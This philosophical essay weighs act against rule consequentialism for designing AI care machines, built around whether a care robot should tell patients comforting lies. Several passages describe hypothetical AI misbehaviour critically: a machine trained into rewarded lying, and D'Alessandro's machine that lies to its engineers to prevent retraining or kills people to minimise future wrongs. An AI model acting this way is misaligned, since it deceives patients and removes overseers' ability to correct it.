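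For everyone else, the best principles are those whose acceptance leads to acts most like the ones an archangel would choose. Unusual cases should count only in proportion to how often they occur and how much is at stake. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational always to wear one, unless you can tell, as an archangel could, which collisions will be the exceptions. The rule would fail for everyone else only if the average extra harm in the 5% were more than 19 times the average harm prevented in the 95%.

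### Machines as archangels

*Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short paper for a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applies similar reasoning to machines, arguing that the appropriate decision procedure depends on the agent's capacities, so some kinds of machine should use different procedures from people. It also applies this argument to the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who aim directly at happiness tend to get less of it. That may be a fact about human psychology, in which case a machine could aim directly at happiness without producing less of it.

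An act utilitarian has good reason to accept that procedures should vary with ability, but this does not mean that a capable machine should calculate. Such a machine might do best with a different set of rules, such as a longer list with more exceptions than a person could learn.

Lucas and Comstock argue for calculation in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*. Their machine would start with the duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross listed, such as keeping promises and not harming others, any of which can give way to another. When the technology allows, it would become a *satisficing* act utilitarian, which looks for an act with good enough expected results, taking into account the effort of finding it. They argue that human beings have one overriding duty, to act as satisficing act utilitarians, and that machines have the same duties as human beings. They consider only one extra duty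 for machines, always to defer to human judgment, and reject it because human judgment is prejudiced. They reject it too quickly, because people's prejudices are a reason to stop checking a machine only if the machine is less prejudiced and somebody can establish that it is.

HedonMed, the future machine that Lucas and Comstock imagine, would follow an ordinary rule when it lacked the time or the facts to finish a calculation. It would keep calculating and drop the rule as soon as it had an answer. In their example, a hospice patient is deciding whether to take morphine. Relatives argue about dependence, clear-headedness and courage, and nobody can weigh it all in time, so the decision is based on a rule such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes".

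Lucas and Comstock present this as a version of Hare's view, but it leaves out the feature that protects Hare's agents from their own mistakes. In a passage they quote, the philosopher Gary Varner says that people who have internalised a rule hesitate to break it even when clear thinking favours doing so. HedonMed would not have this hesitation. It would rely on its rules only when it could not finish a calculation, so they would not prevent errors in the calculations it did finish, such as those that led the first care machine to tell its 90 harmful lies.

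It is also unclear how good HedonMed's decisions must be. Lucas and Comstock say that a good enough decision makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Yet they would have a doctor leave Paul in tolerable pain if giving him the drug meant that Peter would die without it, and they end by giving such machines only the duty to produce the greatest good. The difference matters for the care machine because, if a lie is worth +5 and a tactful question +4, both may be good enough, but a machine that must maximise has to lie.

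Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, argue for moving away from rules for a different reason, that rules fail in unfamiliar situations. They borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. A *situation-action machine* has rules that link particular stimuli to particular responses, while a *choice machine* has a utility function and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Situation-action machines cope badly with anything their designers did not foresee. Machines far more capable than people might change their own design or face conditions that nobody could test, so Shulman and colleagues conclude that such machines should be closer to choice machines, "with values that fully reflect those of humanity", which is a very demanding condition.

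### Reasons for rules that weaken with ability

Slow calculation is the clearest example of a limit that matters less as machines improve. A faster machine can compare more options before it has to answer, although Stenseke showed that speed alone will never make every moral problem tractable. Lack of facts also matters less for a machine that has read a patient's whole file and the records of a million earlier conversations, though it still lacks any facts that nobody wrote down.

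Self-serving bias is harder to classify. Training can produce something very like cooked reasoning, for example by rewarding a care machine for comforting lies that patients rate highly, although Lucas and Comstock, like the Andersons, think that machines are free of self-serving bias. Greater ability would not remove this bias, and a more capable machine might find better arguments for giving in to it. Hare's worry about cooked reasoning applied to intelligent people too. So this reason for following rules weakens only if developers separately remove the bias.

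### A better care machine

Suppose a new care machine recognises 95 of the 100 conversations in which a lie would help and lies by mistake in 9 of the other 900. Its lies are worth 95 × 5 − 9 × 8 = 403, whereas the first machine's lies lost 320. If nothing else changed, the new machine should judge case by case.

But patients will find out that the machine may lie. Suppose each of the 1,000 patients then loses 0.5, because they either worry about whether to believe the machine or ignore its good advice. The total becomes 403 − 500 = −97, and the machine that never lies is better again. The two machines are equally good when the loss from distrust is 403 ÷ 1,000 = 0.403 per patient.

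| Machine | Value of its lies | Trust loss at which it equals a machine that never lies | Total if the trust loss is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | −320 | Worse even with no loss | −820 |
| Better machine | +403 | 0.403 | −97 |
| Perfect machine | +500 | 0.5 | 0 |

A machine that never misjudged a lie would still gain only 500, so going from very good to perfect judgment raises the break-even point only from 0.403 to 0.5. Above 0.5, better judgment cannot make lying worthwhile, because a lie helps one patient in ten and the loss of trust affects all of them.

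Better judgment also makes the machine only a little more believable. Suppose that 400 of the patients are recovering well and the machine truthfully tells them so, and that its only lies are telling other patients the same thing. With the first machine, 170 of 570 such reassurances are false, or 30%. With the better machine it is 104 of 504, or 21%, and with the perfect machine 100 of 500, or 20%. Even if the machine judges perfectly when to lie, a patient who hears good news from it should think there is a one in five chance that it is false.

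A machine that weighed each lie separately could miss this loss. Patients lose trust because they know what the machine is disposed to do, and one more lie barely adds to the loss. The machine would therefore count +5 for a helpful lie and overlook most of the 500. This is also a problem for Hare's claim that an archangel needs no fixed dispositions. If people know that he lies whenever a lie is best, he may do less good than an archangel who has made himself unable to lie and is known to have done so. Keeping the policy secret would help only until somebody discovered it.

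Greater ability also improves the honest machine. If the new machine can pick out 95 patients whom the blunt truth would hurt, it can ask them how much they want to know. If asking is worth +4 for each of them and does no harm in the 9 mistaken cases, the machine gains 95 × 4 = 380 without lying. The lying machine's advantage is then only 403 − 380 = 23, which a trust loss of 0.023 per conversation would cancel.

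The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and a measured figure would have to be in the same units as the benefits of the lies. The designers need to know whether patients who have heard that the machine may lie report fewer symptoms, skip more medicine or have worse health a year later, not just how far patients say they trust it. They could find out by comparing hospitals whose machines openly follow different rules. In the hospitals where the machine never lies, the lying program would run in the background and mark the conversations in which it would have lied. The designers would then leave out those conversations, and the ones in the other hospitals in which the machine did lie, to get two comparable sets of truthful conversations. Any difference in how the patients fared would be an estimate of the trust loss.

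Such a study would have to be large. If patients' outcomes had a standard deviation of 5, an estimate accurate to within about 0.1 would need some 20,000 truthful conversations in each group, and more if patients in the same hospital influenced one another. The study would also have to last long enough for people to discover some of the lies. The loss could be small, since many patients may already assume that doctors soften bad news, or it could spread to the doctors who work alongside the machine.

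### Reasons for rules that remain

Anyone who can influence the inputs of a machine that decides by calculating can manipulate its decisions. Suppose a woman is dying, and her son, who will inherit under her present will, doesn't want her to find out in case she changes it. He tells the care machine that bad news would drive her to despair. The machine has to give his claim some weight, and it will lie once it estimates the chance that a lie would help at above 62%. The son has much less to gain by deceiving a machine that never lies. A more capable machine will detect more of these false claims, but people can also use capable machines to invent them, so how well the machine resists deception depends on its ability relative to the deceiver's.

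Greater ability also doesn't correct a mistake in the values a machine starts with. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, point out that consequentialism has many "free variables", choices that the theory leaves open and on which people's intuitions conflict. Somebody has to settle all of them before a machine can maximise anything. Suppose the designers score the care machine by how patients feel that evening, and that in 300 of the 900 conversations where a lie does harm, the patient goes to bed happier. A machine that maximised this score perfectly would lie 400 times, with a true value of 100 × 5 − 300 × 8 = −1,900. A less capable machine that identified only half of these opportunities would lose 950. With the wrong values, the more capable machine therefore does twice as much damage, all of which a rule against lying would have prevented.

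Predictability becomes more of a problem as machines improve. Cook (2023), in *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics*, defends "top-down" design, in which designers choose ethical principles and build the machine to satisfy them. Two of its advantages are that people can better predict what the machine will do and examine how it reached its decisions. These are advantages over machines that learn their ethics from examples, and they do not automatically favour rules over calculation, since a top-down machine can also calculate, as Jeremy does.

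It also matters what people need to predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its every move, because then they could have played as well as it did, but they could expect its moves to lead to winning positions. A patient asking a machine about a test result is in a worse position, because the patient needs to predict whether this particular answer is true. The patient can predict that from knowing that the machine never lies, but not from knowing that it does whatever is best.

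Cook also considers an objection, inspired by the philosopher Julia Annas, that top-down design treats ethics like following a technical manual. He replies that the objection works only against machines with certain kinds of goals, and he prefers top-down design in settings where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial. Medication reminders might meet that condition, but whether to deceive dying patients is certainly too controversial. Still, patients can benefit from a predictable rule without agreeing that it is ideal, since even someone who approves of kind lies can rely on a machine that never tells any.

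### Rules that become dangerous in capable machines

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that rules are not necessarily the safe choice for a powerful machine. He distinguishes moral alignment, or being guided by plausible moral principles, from safety, or not unduly harming or endangering people. An abusive chatbot that only a few researchers can talk to may be safe without being morally aligned. A consequentialist machine that sacrificed human test subjects for a greater benefit would be following a moral theory but would not be safe.

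D'Alessandro mainly targets deontology, which might seem safer because so many of its rules forbid harm. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. But creating a person leads to all the pains of that person's life as well as all the pleasures. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, a life with 60 units of pleasure and 10 of pain scores 60 − 100 = −40, and having children is wrong. D'Alessandro imagines a powerful machine that accepts this argument and expects people to settle other planets with its help. If the machine aims to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole future, it might judge that killing the roughly 10¹⁰ people now alive is better than helping to create 10²³ more.

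Most deontologists would reply that each agent should follow the rules itself, not reduce the number of violations in the world. D'Alessandro's machine counts only its own violations, but it includes future ones, so the wording of a rule matters a great deal. A care machine with the rule "do not lie" answers truthfully, while one with the goal of telling as few lies as possible might lie to its engineers today to stop them from retraining it to tell a thousand lies next year.

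D'Alessandro suggests that a machine forbidden to kill or lie might still convince a small group of leaders that people should stop having children, and that a superhumanly persuasive machine might not need to deceive anybody. A ban on manipulation would help only if someone could distinguish manipulation from honest argument, which he thinks is hard. Common sense, doubt and social pressure usually restrain people who hold extreme theories, but he warns against relying on these to restrain a machine. His examples concern machines with great power and a comprehensive moral theory, so we can learn little from them about a care machine with a few narrow rules. But they do show that a principle that is harmless in a weak agent can become catastrophic as the agent gains power.

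D'Alessandro argues against the obvious remedy of adding an absolute ban on causing serious harm. Almost every act has some small chance of causing serious harm, so a strict ban would forbid nearly everything. A ban that applied only when the chance was above 1% would forbid an act with a 1.1% chance of killing one person but allow an act with a 0.9% chance of killing a million, which has an expected death toll of 9,000. If every option were above the limit, the ban would give no reason to choose an act that would kill a thousand people over one that would end the human species.

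Hooker's rule to prevent the biggest disaster handles the last case. The designers could handle the other by limiting expected deaths instead of the chance of any death. Either way, the machine has to estimate the size of possible disasters, and a limit on expected deaths also requires it to estimate how likely they are. It has fewer past cases to learn from for these estimates than for any others.

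## Objections to separating the criterion from the procedure

A designer who judges acts by their consequences but builds a machine that follows rules must separate the criterion of right action from the decision procedure. Roff thinks that trying this leads at least to inconsistency, and philosophers have raised similar objections about human agents. Act consequentialists have to explain how they can recommend a procedure and still condemn some of the acts that result. Rule consequentialists avoid that problem by putting rules into the criterion, but they have to explain why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

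### Condemning the honest employee

The employee in Hooker's example, who admits to having left work early, follows the procedure that act consequentialism recommends and does something it counts as wrong. Hooker adds details that rule out hindsight as the explanation. The boss and colleagues were elsewhere that afternoon, so the employee is very confident that nobody would discover a lie, and is nearly certain that the truth will annoy the boss. Suppose the employee could also work all this out in the few seconds before answering. The lie then has the higher expected value too, so the truthful answer is wrong whether the criterion uses actual or expected value.

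Calling an act wrong normally means condemning it, and it seems odd to condemn people for acts they chose in the way the theory told them to. Act consequentialists reply that the procedure and the act are different things, so one can be good and the other bad. J. J. C. Smart gives an example in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). A man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 jumps into a river to save someone from drowning and finds that he has rescued Hitler. Smart thinks that the rescue was wrong, but that the desire to save lives is so useful that people should praise the man and perhaps give him a medal. Most people could accept both judgments, but the rescuer did not know whom he was saving, whereas Hooker's employee knows that a lie would probably be better and tells the truth anyway.

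Blame makes the problem worse. Smart holds that praising and blaming are themselves acts, which people should judge by their effects. A sailor in a just war who captures an enemy submarine commander may be right to honour the commander's courage because this will inspire the sailor's own side, even though that courage has only done harm. Hooker points out that, by the same reasoning, it could be right to blame someone who followed the recommended procedure, did the best possible act, or even both. He accepts that this is consistent but finds it extremely counterintuitive. In his view, people are to blame for wrong acts unless they have an excuse, such as having been secretly drugged, and never for acts that were not wrong.

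Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend act utilitarianism, have conceded part of this. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), Hooker quotes their remark that it is hard to see how blaming someone for following the best procedure could have good consequences. They had also written that people's consciences should reproach them when they have done wrong. Hooker replied with the case of someone paralysed on their deathbed who realises that most of their behaviour failed to maximise utility. Guilt can no longer do any good, so an act utilitarian has to advise against it. In *Doing Our Best For Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept the correction but still think blame should depend on its effects. For example, if a rich person gives 10% of their income to effective charities when very few people give even 1%, blaming them for not giving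 50% may discourage others from giving.

Act consequentialists could instead say that people deserve blame only for doing wrong without an excuse. Hooker objects that the honest employee would still have done wrong by following the right procedure, unless following it counts as an excuse. But there is a good case for counting it as one, and Parfit's Clare relies on a similar excuse when she calls her act blameless wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related position, that people are to blame for choosing acts the recommended procedure forbids, whatever the results. Either way, the theory of blame would no longer be purely consequentialist. *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* recommends such a division, in which consequentialism covers only how people ought to act and other theories answer the remaining moral questions.

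### Assessing everything by its consequences

Global consequentialists prefer to apply a single standard to everything. *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (Ord, 2008) compares several versions of this view. According to Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, the right act, the right motives and the right rules are each the best available. Parfit's version covers even the climate and people's eye colour.

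The obvious objection is that, under this theory, the employee ought to use the best procedure and also ought not to do what it selects. The employee can meet either requirement but not both. Ord's distinction between two kinds of global consequentialism suggests a reply. In the *normative* kind, words such as "right" and "ought" apply to everything. In the *evaluative* kind, which Parfit seems to hold, they apply only to acts, while motives, rules and climates are merely better or worse. On the evaluative view, the employee's only instruction is to do the best act, though there is still a fact about which procedure would be best to have. That procedure can sometimes select the wrong act, just as the best available medical test sometimes gives the wrong result.

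Ord also argues that nothing is simply "best", because a thing's effects depend on its role. The best motives for Jane to have may differ from the best motives for Jane to try to develop, or for someone else to try to instil in her. Likewise, the best rule for a machine to have may differ from the best rule for its designers to try to instil. Suppose a subtle rule would be worth 100 in a machine that had learned it, but half of all attempts to train it produce a machine worth −150. Trying to instil the rule then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so the designers should train a simple rule worth 10 if they can do so reliably.

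The blog post *Ord on Global Consequentialism* (2009) objects that the most fortunate procedure need not be the most rational one. The objection matters to someone who wants to know how a rational agent thinks. But the designers of a care machine want to know which procedure will do the most good for patients, so they can leave the question of rationality open.

Global consequentialism may also add little to act consequentialism. Thornley's *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?* discusses Sarah, a doctor who secretly kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. If nobody will find out and the victim has no family or friends, act consequentialists must say that she acts rightly, but something still seems badly amiss. Global consequentialists can add that she has the wrong motives, because ruthless people do harm in most situations. Thornley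 replies that act consequentialists can say nearly the same thing. Only someone extraordinarily ruthless would do what Sarah did, so her act is evidence that she has acted wrongly before and will do so again.

This reasoning also applies to the care machine. If a family discovers that the machine told their father a lie that helped him, they learn that it judges case by case. That disposition does more harm than good, so they have good reason to be alarmed even though the lie was the right act.

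### What the criterion is still for

Bernard Williams, in his half of Smart and Williams, doubts that a utilitarian can separate the criterion from the procedure. People want to know which act is right mainly when they are deciding what to do. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, they should then ask which act has the best consequences, so the criterion becomes their decision procedure.

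Williams accepts rules of thumb that save time. For example, stopping a billing process to deal with one item may cost a company more than it loses on that item. But once somebody has stopped the process and noticed the loss, there is no point in ignoring it. Williams concludes that a utilitarian who uses rules to save time should watch for exceptions and act on them. That follows if saving time is the rule's only purpose, but the care machine has another reason to keep its rule, because most of the exceptions it thinks it has noticed are mistakes.

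Designers also use the criterion to decide which machine to choose. But part of Williams's objection still holds. Designers compare machines by adding up the value of what each one does, and they don't need to know which individual answers were wrong. Knowing how much good the missed lies would have done is useful, because that is what a better procedure could gain. Calling the truthful answers "wrong" adds nothing to the calculation, and it matters only if something follows from it, such as blame or a duty to make amends.

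### Following a rule that does less good

Rule consequentialists don't have to call the honest answers wrong, but Smart accuses them of "rule worship". They presumably care about rules because they care about human happiness, so it seems irrational to keep a rule when they know breaking it would make people happier. Smart thinks it is irrelevant that keeping the rule is usually best. He also rejects the reply that it is better for everybody to keep the rule than for nobody to, because it is also possible for some people to keep it while others don't.

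Smart's objection hardly applies to the care machine, because the machine almost never knows that a lie would help. It applies more clearly to a doctor who has excellent evidence that a particular lie would do good and could never be discovered. Hooker's rule about preventing disasters would let the doctor lie to save the patient's life. For a smaller benefit, a rule consequentialist has to say that the lie is wrong even though everyone would be better off.

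Critics call rule consequentialism incoherent because it seems to combine a commitment to maximising the good with a refusal to do so. Hooker answers that neither the theory nor its adherents need that commitment. The theory claims only that people should select rules by their consequences and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes Sue, whose basic moral aim is to do what she can defend impartially. She believes that acting on impartially justified rules meets this aim, and that rule consequentialism gives the best account of such rules. Sue can therefore coherently keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

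Sue's position is consistent, but it depends on how she came to hold the theory. Hooker's main argument for rule consequentialism is that it fits and explains people's moral convictions better than its rivals do. The objection is stronger against someone who starts from the premise that morality is for producing good results. That includes Parfit in his 2017 argument, which begins from how well things go, and probably most developers who choose a machine's rules by measuring outcomes. They could borrow a suggestion from the philosopher Susan Wolf, whom Hooker quotes, that the point of morality as a social practice may be to bring about the greatest good, even though this is not the point of any one person's life. Similarly, a game's rules may exist to entertain the spectators, although each player is trying to win.

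### Adding exceptions one at a time

David Lyons argued in 1965 that rule utilitarianism ends up requiring exactly the same acts as act utilitarianism. As Smart summarises the argument, if breaking a rule would sometimes have the best results, that is evidence for a better rule with an exception for those circumstances. Whatever would lead an act utilitarian to break the old rule therefore leads a rule utilitarian to revise it.

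For example, suppose the care machine's designers add exceptions to its rule against lying. They first allow lies to patients whose files contain a doctor's note recommending a lie. Next they allow lies to confused patients who keep asking for a spouse who has died, then to patients who are too frightened to sleep before an operation, and finally in every other kind of conversation where a lie would help. The numbers below are hypothetical.

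| Exceptions to "do not lie" | Value if the machine never misapplies them | Helpful lies told | Harmful lies told | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor's note | 100 | 20 | 2 | 84 |
| Also confused patients | 250 | 45 | 15 | 105 |
| Also frightened patients | 400 | 65 | 50 | −75 |
| Every helpful case | 500 | 80 | 90 | −320 |

The second column shows the collapse. Each exception adds value, and the final rule permits lies in exactly the 100 conversations where an act utilitarian would require them. But the last column rises and then falls, because the machine has to recognise which exception applies. Once the list includes every helpful case, recognising an exception is the same task as judging case by case whether a lie would help.

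This is one version of the standard reply to Lyons. Rule consequentialists such as Hooker compare codes by the results of people's accepting them, not by the results of perfect obedience. Long lists of exceptions do badly on that test, partly because they are hard to teach. They also reduce trust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people tempted to steal will persuade themselves that an exception applies, and others will then feel less sure that their property is safe. In the care machine's case, even the second exception may not be worth having. If it made each of the 1,000 patients only 0.03 worse off through distrust, the value would fall from 105 to 75, below the 84 from one exception.

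Smart thought the collapse went further than Lyons did. No finite list of rules can cover every unforeseen situation, so the only rule certain to match act utilitarianism is "maximize probable benefit". *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* replies that people who internalised that one rule would constantly try to calculate, with the usual bad results.

Exceptions also don't always settle what to do. Lyons discussed rules such as "do not walk on the grass", which a few people can break without doing harm. His solution was to make the rule depend on how many people have already crossed the lawn. Smart noticed that this fails when people have to act without knowing what the others are doing, because what each should do depends on everyone else's choice. Holly Smith gives the example of three factory owners in this position.

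### Room for millions of exceptions

The argument from the difficulty of teaching rules is much weaker for a machine. A machine can store a million exceptions and retrieve the relevant one almost instantly. Smart's single rule would take up even less memory than "do not lie" with one exception, so the difficulty of teaching gives no reason to prefer a moderate list of rules. Hooker's version of the theory doesn't settle how complicated a machine's rules should be, because it excludes any generation that comes after a development that makes complex codes much easier to internalise.

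Finding good exceptions is still hard. Suppose the designers consider a million narrowly defined kinds of conversation, in each of which a lie helps only 47% of the time, and their records contain five lies of each kind. The chance that all five helped is 0.47⁵, or about 2.3%, so about 23,000 kinds would have a perfect record by luck. A machine that made an exception for each of these would acquire 23,000 harmful exceptions. To avoid this, the designers would need far more data, or fewer and broader exceptions. This reason for keeping rules short does not depend on limited memory.

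The argument from trust also holds, but it supports simple rules only where people rely on the machine. Patients rely on its reassurances. They don't need to predict the order in which it visits rooms or when it reminds a nurse to restock a cupboard, so a rule about those things could have a great many exceptions without worrying anybody. In such areas a rule consequentialist can accept that the best rule will require much the same acts as act consequentialism. Lyons's argument would be a serious objection only if the same were true of lying, promising and physical harm.

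### Secrecy and publicity

Act consequentialists may also be hard to trust, because they may do more good if people don't know what they believe. A Pomona College page quotes Sidgwick's conclusion that secrecy may make an act right that would otherwise be wrong, and that this opinion should be "kept comparatively secret". Sidgwick added that utilitarians might reasonably want most people to avoid their theory altogether, because its calculations are so vague and complex that people would probably apply them badly.

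Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to embrace it. Embracing a theory means both believing it and relying on it in deliberation. By this definition, act utilitarianism is esoteric even if everybody believes it, as long as some people should not use it to make decisions. Most critics object more narrowly to hiding the theory from people.

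Williams begins with Smart's example of a utilitarian among people whose morality consists of magical taboos. Smart says the utilitarian should praise and blame them according to the taboos if weakening the taboos would do more harm than good. Williams objects that blame works partly because the people blamed think it is about whether they deserve it. If they learned that its only purpose was to influence them, it would lose some of its effect, so the practice depends on their ignorance. He thinks a utilitarian elite governing people with other beliefs would have to manipulate them, and would very probably need coercion or severe political restrictions to stay in power.

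Hooker accepts Rawls's publicity condition. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), he takes it to mean that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for guiding people's reactions to one another, and for justifying one's conduct to others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. They argue that if consequences are what matter, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend. They have also written that when such a breach comes to light, the public should in some cases react with hostility, because otherwise people will think that the rule no longer holds. The agent would then have done the right thing and still ought to face condemnation. (The idea has modern uses. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, consider whether it could help act consequentialists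 with climate change, where no individual's contribution seems to make the difference.)

Part of this dispute is about the word "wrong". De Lazari-Radek and Singer use it for whatever there is decisive reason not to do. Hooker objects that someone who picks their least favourite flavour of sorbet acts against decisive reasons but does nothing morally wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that, for a hedonistic utilitarian, the choice is slightly wrong because it produces less pleasure. Hooker uses "wrong" for what deserves blame, which naturally leads to rules that everyone can know. If both sides stated which meaning they intended, they could agree about much of this and still disagree about whether secretly breaking a rule is ever justified.

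De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine a world containing one genius and a million people of very low intelligence. The best rules for general acceptance there would have to be extremely simple, and it seems absurd to require the genius to follow them. Hooker concedes that the case for shared rules is weaker when people differ this much, and says that rule utilitarians were thinking of populations with broadly similar abilities. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that people's abilities in the actual world are not broadly similar either. A machine far more capable than its users would make the differences in ability even larger.

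But the concession is narrower than it seems. The genius could learn better rules than other people can, but might still do harm by keeping them secret, since the others have to decide whether to believe what the genius tells them. Secrecy is also harder for a machine that exists in many copies. If each secret lie has a 0.1% chance of coming to light, someone who tells 20 of them has about a 2% chance of exposure. If thousands of copies tell 10,000 such lies between them, exposure is almost certain, and it discredits every copy.

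### Designers who believe one thing and teach another

Suppose the care machine's designers are act utilitarians who train it to believe that lying is wrong in itself. They could still tell patients openly that a few lies would help, that the machine can't reliably tell which ones, and that they therefore built it never to lie. Sidgwick's reason for secrecy was that people who learned the theory would apply it badly. But patients who learn the designers' theory can't make the machine apply it, so they can know the designers' criterion and still rely on the machine not to lie.

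The designers might have more reason to hide a rule's real purpose from the machine, because a machine that knew the purpose might start looking for conversations in which it didn't apply. Developers could test this by training one version to believe that lying is always wrong and another to know the designers' actual reasons, then giving both persuasive arguments for telling a particular lie and comparing how often they gave in.

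Even if the first version proved more reliable, its false belief would have disadvantages. Suppose a patient asks why it never lies, and it answers sincerely that lying is always wrong. The machine has not lied, but its designers have used it to tell the patient something they think is false. It would also be less useful in revising the rule, because if patients' needs changed and the rule began to do more harm than good, it would have no reason to report this. Parfit had the same worry about a population that had forgotten why it adopted its morality.

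Williams's complaint about manipulation applies most clearly to the patients. Designers could also wrong a machine by giving it false beliefs, but only if it has interests of its own. In either case, the designers owe patients an honest account of how the machine behaves.

### Who answers for a wrong act

The machine might truthfully tell a patient about a serious diagnosis, after which the patient panics, leaves the hospital and dies without treatment. A comforting lie would have kept the patient there, but nothing in the patient's file suggested that it would. Act and rule utilitarians will disagree about whether telling the truth was wrong, but both have to decide what the family can demand and from whom.

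People can ask the machine to follow its procedure and report accurately what it did. They can't reasonably expect it to have made an exception that its designers deliberately ruled out. If it had broken the rule, that would point to a fault in its training or testing, and its developers would have to answer for it.

Smart's view that blame should depend on its effects is easier to accept for machines, since the nearest equivalent is retraining, which developers do to change how a machine will act. For the same reason, they should not "blame" a machine for following a good rule. Suppose they penalised each of the 100 truthful answers that turned out worse than a lie. The machine can't reliably tell those conversations from the others, so it would learn to lie in many similar ones too, and could end up like the calculating machine that the designers rejected. This supports de Lazari-Radek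 and Singer's remark that blaming someone for following the best procedure is unlikely to do any good.

We can expect more of the designers, because they had time to think and compare alternatives. The family can ask which other rules they considered, how they tested them, whether they told patients how the machine behaves, and whether they will review the rule in light of this death. If they installed the first rule they thought of, the machine's following it correctly does not excuse them.

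If the designers chose carefully, they may deserve no blame, but they can't say the harm was unforeseeable. Williams observes that anyone who adopts a rule of thumb knows in advance that it will sometimes give a bad result. The designers knew that about 100 truthful answers in every 1,000 would be worse than a lie, though not which ones. Their defence is that every alternative they knew of would have done more harm overall. The family could accept this and still ask for compensation, arguing that one patient should not bear all the harm from a rule that benefits all the others.
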